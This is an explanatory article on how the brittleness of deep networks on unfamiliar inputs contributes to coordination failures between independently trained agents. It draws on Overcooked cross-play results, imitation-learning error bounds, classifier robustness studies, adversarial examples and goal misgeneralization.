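# Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar partners: how the brittleness of deep networks contributes to coordination failures between learned agents

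## Learned agents, unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar inputs

A learned agent is a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two agents that train together on a shared task usually become good at it. When one of them is paired with a partner it did not train with, human or machine, the team often does much worse and sometimes stands still. Researchers have measured this drop since at least 2017 and still disagree about its cause. The new partner may do the task in an incompatible way, or may lead the agent into situations that were missing from its training, where its neural network gives unreliable output.

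One small example comes from Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game about two cooks in one kitchen. Most researchers use the version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup onto a plate and serve it, earning the team 20 points per soup. Carroll and colleagues also put their trained agents online for anyone to play with. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried these agents in the simplest kitchen and found that a human could make them stop making progress by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in a corner or repeatedly put an onion down and picked it up again, although they were still capable of every step that the next soup required.

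### Scoring a pair of policies

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Here the policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward (in Overcooked, 20 for a soup), and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to favour actions that led to more reward. The easiest training partner to obtain is another copy of the agent, or a second agent that learns alongside it. Both arrangements are called self-play.

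The score of a team belongs to the pair. Write π₁ for the first agent's policy, π₂ for the second's and rₜ for the shared reward at step t. Then

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

is the average total reward over many episodes (some authors also discount later rewards). Self-play training looks for a pair with the highest J. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, pointed out that a complicated task often has many such pairs, and that separately trained agents have no reason to settle on the same one, much as two countries may settle on different sides of the road. Their name for the problem, zero-shot coordination, covers any case where an agent must cooperate with an independently trained partner without earlier interaction.

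To test for it, researchers repeat the training several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the network's initial parameters. They then mix the teams. Playing agents from separate runs together is cross-play, and the scores fill a matrix. Here is an invented one for three training runs in a kitchen:

| | Second cook from run A | Second cook from run B | Second cook from run C |
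|---|---|---|---|
| First cook from run A | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| First cook from run B | 160 | 220 | 40 |
| First cook from run C | 40 | 40 | 180 |

The diagonal cells show the scores of teams that trained together, and their mean, 200, is the self-play score. The other six cells sum to 480, so their mean, the cross-play score, is 80. The difference of 120 points is the self-play–cross-play gap. The matrix need not be symmetric, because the two cooks may start in different places or have different jobs.

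Averages of this kind can mislead. Runs A and B coordinate well, and nearly all the failures involve C. Without C, the gap shrinks to 210 − 170 = 40. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, observed that real cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values in this way, so a few seeds may be unrepresentative. They also found that, for one training method and one card game, partners that differ only by seed are a fair stand-in for partners that another laboratory built. Across 11 working implementations with eight seeds each, agents averaged 4.89 points with unfamiliar partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with those from a different one. The result leaves open how well cross-play stands in for play with humans.

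### How a new partner becomes a new input

Swapping the partner changes nothing about the kitchen. The agent's inputs change all the same, and the reason lies in how an episode unfolds. At each step the agent observes the state of the game and acts; so does the partner. The rules combine both actions with the current state to produce the next state, which the agent then observes. The probability of a whole episode is therefore a product over its steps:

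P(episode) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π₁(a₁|sₜ) · π₂(a₂|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, a₁, a₂)

where ρ gives the starting state, T the rules of the game, and a₁ and a₂ the two agents' actions at step t. Replace π₂ by a stranger's policy and one factor changes at every step. ρ, T, the reward and the agent's own network stay as they were, yet different states now come up, in different proportions. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between the inputs met in training and those met in use a distribution shift.

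Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write that self-play optimises the score over episodes produced by two co-adapted policies, while evaluation with an unfamiliar partner involves different episodes. They add that deep networks often behave unpredictably on unseen inputs, which leads to coordination failures. They make this claim in their introduction, citing earlier work, to motivate a new training method. This view is now common. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) calls the shift in partners between training and deployment the central difficulty of zero-shot coordination.

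A shift in partners involves more than a shift in inputs, however. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, note that from one agent's point of view the other is "part of the environment". What the agent faces is the rule

T₁(s′|s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂|s) · T(s′|s, a₁, a₂), summed over the partner's actions a₂.

A new π₂ changes this rule, with two effects. The agent encounters unfamiliar states, and familiar actions in familiar states lead to different outcomes. The plates on the counters are an example of an unfamiliar state, and the sensible response (use a plate or walk past it) is the same whoever left them there. The second effect occurs when two cooks meet in a narrow passage, each used to a partner who gives way. Both have seen this state many times, but the move that always worked now causes a collision, and the right move depends on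 who the other cook is. Knott and colleagues built this distinction into their tests of Overcooked agents. Some tests check a response that should stay the same with any partner, and others check a response that should vary with the partner. Practice in a wider range of situations could fix the problem with the plates but not the one in the passage.

Unfamiliar states can cause trouble even when they are rare. Suppose a new partner produces one with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. A standard Overcooked episode lasts 400 steps, so the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. At 0.1% per step, it is still about one in three. Independence is a simplification, because a plate on a counter stays there until someone moves it. Real unfamiliar states therefore come in stretches, so at the same average rate they affect fewer episodes but last longer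 in each.

The damage then depends on how quickly the agent recovers, if it does. If each step has a 1% chance of bringing an unfamiliar state, an agent that freezes permanently at the first one completes about 97 of its 400 steps on average. If it instead recovers after losing five steps each time, it loses roughly 20 steps in total.

Agents trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft without ever training with a human, but those games are competitive. Carroll and colleagues suggested that wrongly expecting a human to play well does less harm in competition than in cooperation. In their example of a competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it counts on the human to choose well, but the human makes a mistake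 and both get 1. The argument depends on the agent still playing well in the position the mistake creates.

### How errors compound

A theorem about imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples, makes the role of recovery precise. The copy's small mistakes take it to places where the expert never went, where it has no examples to go on and makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the harm. Let a task last T steps and cost between 0 and 1 per step. Let the learner choose differently from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert visits. Writing K for the expected total cost,

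K(learner) ≤ K(expert) + T²ε.

The learner first goes wrong at step t with probability at most εₜ. In the worst case it never recovers, which adds at most T − t + 1 to the total cost. Summing εₜ(T − t + 1) over all steps gives at most T²ε, because the εₜ sum to Tε. With T = 400 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 160 units of extra cost out of a possible 400. If each mistake added one unit of cost and did not affect later steps, the expected extra cost would be only 400 × 0.001 = 0.4. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 1,600, which gives no information because the total cost cannot exceed 400.

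The theorem assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour away from the expert's path, which is why its bound is so high. The bound is also tight, since some tasks do show the quadratic growth. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a smaller upper bound for tasks in which mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measure ε in the situations that the learner itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Their remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches, and trains it on what the expert would have done there.

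Both results also apply to partners if the agent that stays is treated as a fixed part of the task, its old partner as the expert and the new partner as the imperfect copy. If the newcomer departs from the old partner's choices in a fraction ε of the situations that the old team visits, the team's score (scaled to at most 1 per step) can fall by at most T²ε. In the gentler bound, u is now the most that one unexpected action by the partner can lower the score. An agent that recovers from a misplaced plate within five steps has a u of about 5, and at ε = 0.001 it can lose about 2 units over the episode. For an agent that freezes, u can approach 400. In a clash of conventions, u is small because each collision in the passage may lower the score very little, but ε is large because the newcomer departs from the old partner's habits every time the two cooks meet.

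How often anything like the worst case occurs is a separate question. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied copying experts in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state. Its experiments suggest that errors grow with the length of the task more because of misspecification, meaning that no policy available to the learner matches the expert, than because of a shortage of examples. Unlike imitators, agents trained by reinforcement learning act for themselves during training, so they visit the states that their own mistakes lead to and get practice at recovering. But self-play gives them little practice at recovering from a stranger's habits, beyond what they get from the training partner's random slips.

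### Three causes of the gap

Gessler and colleagues trace the gap between self-play and cross-play to three possible causes: poor training, brittle policies and incompatible conventions. A brittle policy works in familiar situations but fails in unfamiliar ones that it could in principle handle. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting together, and it is useful only if both partners follow it. To help distinguish these causes, researchers can train the agents by self-play in a much wider range of situations, without adding new partners, and then measure the matrix again.

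Poor training is an easily overlooked cause, because it can produce a gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when there is no coordination problem. Suppose nine of ten training runs produce agents that score 200 points with any partner except the tenth, which never learned to cook, and every team the tenth joins scores zero. The failed run takes part in one of the ten self-play pairings but 18 of the 90 ordered cross-play pairings, so the self-play average is 180 and the cross-play average is 160. Wider practice might fix the tenth run or make learning harder for all ten, and in either case the self-play scores should change too.

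*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports on agents trained for 92,160 steps in a small Overcooked kitchen. Those trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm, scored 18.5 with their own partners and 3.0 across ten partners they had never met, a loss of 84%. They spent 28% of all time steps colliding with the partner or blocked. The paper attributes the loss to rigid conventions, and the collisions suggest something similar. But at the usual 20 points a soup, a score of 18.5 is less than one soup per episode, so these agents had barely learned to cook. Agents trained with a rival learning rule in the same experiment scored 2.8 with their own partners and 10.0 with the unfamiliar ones. This negative gap is little evidence of good teamwork, because both scores are also below one soup per episode.

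If brittle policies are to blame, training agents on a wider range of situations should raise their cross-play scores towards their self-play scores, while the self-play scores stay about the same. The agents would only need to cope with the unfamiliar situations their partners create, without agreeing on shared conventions.

If incompatible conventions cause the gap, it should remain, because each run still settles on its own habits and now follows them in more situations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found roughly this in a foraging game where two agents earn a reward only by reaching the same one of two goals and staying there. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many different places did well when the goals moved somewhere new, but their scores dropped when the partner was new. When both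 were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied environments do not keep self-play agents from forming conventions in this game, which is plausible because the pair must settle on which goal to meet at. Tests that vary both the partner and the environment are rare. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of which vary the partner but not the kitchen.

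Wider practice cannot fully separate brittleness from differences of convention, because both can contribute to the same failure. One pair of cooks may circle the counter clockwise and another anticlockwise. This difference of convention is perhaps harmless, since a competent cook could work around it. But if an agent stops because it has never seen a pot from the other side, brittleness has turned a small disagreement into a total failure. Wider practice would then remove most of the loss even though the disagreement remained. It may also change which conventions form, as habits that depend on a fixed starting position stop working. A gap that closes is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of brittleness. Two toy games, the Button Game and the lever game, avoid this problem by separating brittleness from incompatible conventions.

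### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, took an early measurement of the gap, before the field had settled on its present vocabulary. They placed two agents in a grid world, each with a limited field of view, and let each learn independently, treating the other as part of its surroundings. They repeated the training with only the random seed changed, paired the resulting agents in every combination and averaged 100 episodes per pair. Their measure, joint policy correlation, is the cross-play matrix with the gap expressed as a proportion:

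R₋ = (D − O) / D

where D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the other cells. For the invented kitchen matrix above it would be 120/200, or 60%.

| Game and map | Own partner (D) | Partner from another run (O) | Loss (R₋) | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
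| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

(For small3 the published means work out at 60.7%, slightly below the published 62.5%.)

In Laser Tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, and the table adds up both players' points. The game is not cooperative in the way Overcooked is, so a low total means that two agents that had not trained together made fewer tags between them. The loss grew as the maps got larger and the agents could see less of them. It almost vanished in Gathering, where each agent collects apples, and in Pathfind, where both must reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination. A different partner in Gathering empties different patches of the field, so the agent must see somewhat different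 scenes. The loss there was only 0.3%, so scene changes of that size were evidently harmless.

Lanctot and colleagues called the Laser Tag result overfitting to the other agent's policy, a description that fits brittle policies and incompatible conventions equally well. Their remedy, training each agent against a mixture of many policies, cut the loss on the largest map from 71.7% to 15.0%. Agents trained this way encounter more kinds of behaviour in the other player and, through them, more parts of the map and more situations. Either kind of experience could account for the improvement, so it does not separate the two explanations.

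## How deep networks behave on inputs unlike their training data

The idea that brittle policies cause coordination failures depends on the more general claim that a deep network's output becomes unreliable when its input is unlike anything in its training data. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from image classifiers, which take the pixels of a photograph and return a label such as "toucan". A classifier has no partner and forms no conventions, so its failures on new inputs come only from the network and its training data.

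### What training leaves open

A network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It returns an output for any input of the right size, including pure noise. Training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to lower the average error on N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. No other inputs enter the sum, so two settings of θ that give the same outputs on the examples get the same score, even if their outputs differ greatly on other inputs. A network that does well on the examples usually also does well on new inputs that resemble them. On inputs less like the examples, the output depends on things the examples don't determine, such as the network's design and the random values it started from. In reinforcement learning, the situations the agent visited during training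 serve as the examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the usual test of fresh examples from the same source as the training data. One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model, which involves no neural network. At first, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2 and hence the same early curve, so fitting the early data more carefully would not help to choose between them. Yet at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious at once in the first epidemic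 and less than 5% in the second.

### Natural shift

Natural shift is a change in inputs that nobody has tailored to the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced an early large test of it, ImageNet-C, built from the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, including snow, motion blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity each, and tested networks trained only on clean pictures. To make the corruptions comparable, they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, and expressed the result as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. On clean photographs, ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). On corrupted ones it scored 76.7, only about 23% better than AlexNet.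 They also measured how much each network's error rose from clean to corrupted images, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Accuracy can fall even when the new images are not corrupted. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection of ImageNet's test set as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop. The researchers also doubted that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test set, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and the better ones lost slightly less. When they kept only the easiest of the new photographs,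 the drop almost disappeared. The networks were therefore sensitive to a small increase in difficulty, but a model's score on the old set still predicted its score on the new one well.

The old score is a much worse guide to differences between models from the same training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also ran the final stage of training 30 times, with different seeds and starting values, on BiT, a larger network that had already trained on about 300 million images. They tested every copy on severely corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy ± the standard deviation across copies.

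| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ImageNet test | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost equally on the usual test, but the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated images. That spread was still small compared with the loss all the copies shared, which averaged 56 points. The seed had a larger effect on individual answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels 24.5% of the time on ordinary photographs of the kinds of object also found in ObjectNet, and 50.9% of the time on ObjectNet itself. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%.

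If policies behave like these classifiers, two cooks from separate training runs will make similar choices in familiar kitchens and different ones in unfamiliar kitchens, even where no convention is involved. A difference in behavior between agents trained with different seeds is therefore weak evidence that they have learned incompatible conventions.

These tests are several years old, and newer classifiers do better. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increased shifts such as a cartoon or painting style and recorded where each classifier began to fail. Larger models tolerated larger shifts, partly because they were already more accurate. The training recipe also mattered. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was less robust than DeiT3, a transformer trained with a modern recipe, although ConvNeXt was more accurate on ordinary images.

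Models that combine images and text are also brittle on unfamiliar inputs. *RemoteShield* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, reports that corrupted images still substantially affect these models' reasoning, in ways that vary by task and model family. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots. Among several small image-text models that *CLIMP* (2026) compared, the best averaged 35.2% on five altered versions of ImageNet. That score reflects the general weakness of small models as well as the effect of the altered images, so we can infer little from it about the largest systems of 2026. Those systems have also trained on far more varied data, so fewer inputs are new to them.

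### Adversarial examples

A second line of research began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Instead of waiting for a difficult picture, they searched for one. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images, which were hard to tell from the originals, adversarial examples.

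In experiments with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes chosen by searching for errors caused far more mistakes than larger random noise. One network with two hidden layers misread 1.64% of new, unaltered digits. Changes found by the search, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, made it misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 made it misread 5% of the digits. The researchers describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image is unlikely to find.

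Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are complex, as researchers had first thought. To see why a linear function is vulnerable, suppose a score adds up 784 pixel values, as many as a digit image has, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.9. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. The advantage of choosing the directions deliberately grows with the number of inputs.

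Average failure under shift and worst-case failure under search are thus separate quantities. Hendrycks and Dietterich define them as follows, for a classifier f and an image x with correct label y:

average-case robustness = E_c [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ]

worst-case robustness = min P(f(x + δ) = y), over all changes δ smaller than a budget b

Robustness to common corruptions is measured as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness is measured against an attacker who picks the change that does the most damage to a particular classifier. If one in a million small changes to a picture causes an error, the classifier has nearly perfect average accuracy on those changes but still fails when an attacker picks the harmful one. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that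 networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

Worst-case accuracy has improved slowly, even among classifiers trained to resist attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested such classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing the attacker to change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. A model from 2020 correctly labelled 70.5% of the original photographs and 40.0% of the attacked ones. For a model from 2024, the figures were 79.1% and 53.1%. The newer model still lost about a third of its correct answers when colour values changed by less than 2% of their range.

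Attacks on one network sometimes carry over to another. Digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool the network above also fooled a similar but wider network 6.6% of the time, even though the wider network had made no errors under larger random noise. In a theoretical model with random inner weights, however, D'Amour and colleagues constructed a shift that tripled one network's error but hardly affected others of equal accuracy.

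Average-case results are a better guide to zero-shot coordination than worst-case results, because an ordinary new partner does not search for another agent's weak points. They are still only a rough guide, because a partner's habits are not random noise either. A human who always leaves plates on the counter keeps creating the same unfamiliar situation, and if the agent handles that situation badly, it fails every time. Worst-case results matter when an opponent trains specifically to beat one agent, as in the later experiments with simulated robots and Go.

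### Confidence far from the data

Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so the output is a linear function plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a classifier approaches 100% as an input moves farther away in almost any direction.

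The case of two classes needs only a few lines. Take an input x and move it outwards along a ray by multiplying it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one cannot return to it. As there are finitely many of them, the ray must finally enter a region and stay there. From then on, the scores of the two classes are

f₁(αx) = α(v₁·x) + a₁ and f₂(αx) = α(v₂·x) + a₂,

where v₁, v₂, a₁ and a₂ no longer change. The classifier converts the scores into a confidence in class 1:

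p₁ = e^f₁ / (e^f₁ + e^f₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αm + c)), with m = (v₁ − v₂)·x and c = a₁ − a₂.

As α grows, p₁ approaches 1 if m is positive and 0 if m is negative, so the classifier's confidence in one of the two classes approaches 100%. The exception is m = 0, which occurs in almost no direction unless v₁ and v₂ are identical. Suppose m = 0.5, c = −1 and the ray has entered its last region by α = 2. The confidence in class 1 is then 50% at α = 2, 98% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20, whether or not the input still resembles anything in class 1.

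Hein and colleagues also showed that this overconfidence comes from the network's design. A radial basis function network, whose units respond less the farther an input is from stored reference points, gives nearly equal confidence to all classes far from its training data. They noted that their theorem applies only when inputs can grow without bound, whereas a pixel has a maximum brightness. Most games also have bounded inputs, such as a partner's distance in a kitchen of fixed size.

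Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks that predict a number instead of a class. They proved that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. If v is the direction, t the distance and h a further step, then

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t grows,

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. In their experiments the line began almost immediately outside the training range, for networks of various depths and widths. A network that has learned x² between −1 and 1 and carries on with the slope it had at the edge predicts about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. The output is perfectly regular, and wrong.

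Extrapolation can also succeed. Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough examples and they cover all directions. Performance dropped when they fixed one input to a constant or allowed only negative values. They connect this condition to missing combinations of features, such as a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A new partner presents an agent with something closer to a missing combination than to an enormous input, because the plates, the pot and the counters are all familiar but their arrangement is new.

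### Drift towards a constant guess

The belief that networks behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs has a serious challenger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, including sketches, blurred faces and product reviews by new customers. The outputs tended to drift towards one fixed value. It was often close to the best guess that a network could make without seeing the input at all,

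f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ).

For a classifier, f* is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each a probability of 10%. The classifier therefore becomes less confident as the inputs get stranger, whereas confidence rises far along Hein and colleagues' ray.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the way signals pass through the layers. Training fits the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. In the trained networks they examined, those constants alone produced roughly the best constant guess. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. Early in training, networks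 learn to match how often each answer occurs before they use the input.

The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Multiplying an image by a large α also strengthens the signal inside the network, so the signal cannot fade. Blurring the image or redrawing it as a sketch keeps the pixels within their normal range but removes the patterns that the weights respond to.

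| Result | Kind of input | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | Scaled up without limit, ReLU classifier | Near-certainty in one class |
| Xu and colleagues | Outside the training range, ReLU network predicting a number | A straight line along each direction |
| Kang and colleagues | Normal range, many dimensions, unfamiliar content | Drift towards a constant guess |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Normal range, tiny searched change | A wrong label of the attacker's choice |

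Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift toward a constant guess. Adversarial digits produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits and moved the output away from the constant guess. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effects in a network that estimated age. The network's estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

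For an agent, a constant guess would be an action, or a mix of actions, that ignores the situation. Kang and colleagues left tasks with many steps to future research, and reinforcement learning has no fixed list of right answers from which to calculate f*, so their result may not explain why the Overcooked agents stood in a corner. It does show that "unpredictable" is a poor general description of networks under shift, but a predictable network can still be unreliable, since a cook that always takes the same step is no more useful than one that moves at random.

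### Competent agents with the wrong target

On unfamiliar inputs, an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong goal, rather than behave randomly or fall back on a constant guess. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still crossed the level skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the far wall. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, so the reward did not favour learning to get the coin.

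Similarly, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

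Which target an agent learns to pursue can depend on its random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment in a smaller maze and trained over 1,000 agents. In one test, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Some preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained competent. Yellow on a screen combines red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either colour channel. Both work equally well until a purely green or purely red object appears. The channel explains only part of the variation, and some seeds produced rare preferences. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly competent and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

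These agents trained alone, yet separate runs produced stable, conflicting habits because the training levels never required them to choose between the two colours. This is a gap in state coverage, but if two agents had needed to meet at the same object, an observer might well have blamed incompatible conventions. In a kitchen, an agent may likewise learn to go to the counter where its partner always left the plates, instead of looking for a plate.

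More varied training often corrects the target an agent pursues, though the variety needed depends on the game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the last 20% of each level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variety, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared in quite a large area around it.

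In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when levels that distinguish the intended target from its substitute are too rare to ensure that training rules out an agent that follows the substitute. Let α now be the share of training levels in which the two require different behaviour, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the substitute loses at most α on average. If training stops anywhere within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it may return that agent. With α = 0.01, the average loss is at most 0.01, which is easy to overlook.

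Their remedy is to train the agent on levels where its regret, the difference between the best achievable score and its own score, is highest. An automatic level designer searches for these levels, and as long as the agent ignores the coin, they include levels where the coin is off the agent's usual route. In theory, an agent that keeps its highest regret below ε scores within ε of the best achievable score on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, current versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. The guarantee covers only situations that the designer can create, so it extends to a stranger's unfamiliar behaviour only if someone first builds partners that behave that way.

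### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If training cannot cover every input, a system might still detect unfamiliar ones and respond safely. The simplest detectors reject any input for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes. This works to some extent when outputs drift towards a constant guess, because confidence falls as inputs become less familiar. It fails on Hein and colleagues' ray, where confidence rises as inputs move farther from the training data. Rescaling the scores does not fix this, because dividing αm + c by a constant only delays the rise.

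Changing the network helps more. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. This solves the problem for extreme inputs, but the proof does not cover milder changes, such as a new arrangement of plates.

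Another method compares several networks trained with different seeds and treats disagreement as a warning. In D'Amour and colleagues' ObjectNet results, two copies of BiT agreed on 74.7% of the images, but each was right on only about 52.0%, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least 22.7%. The method would miss those errors. For ResNet-50 the minimum is 23.2%. Using more than two copies would catch more errors, but not those that all the copies share. Disagreement also gives false alarms, as two copies of BiT differed on 9.4% of comparable ordinary photographs.

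Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors, so false alarms are hard to avoid. Kang and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a small model built to distinguish test images from training images. They note that a test set containing only one familiar type of image gets a high score because it differs so much from the varied training set, even though the network may handle it well.

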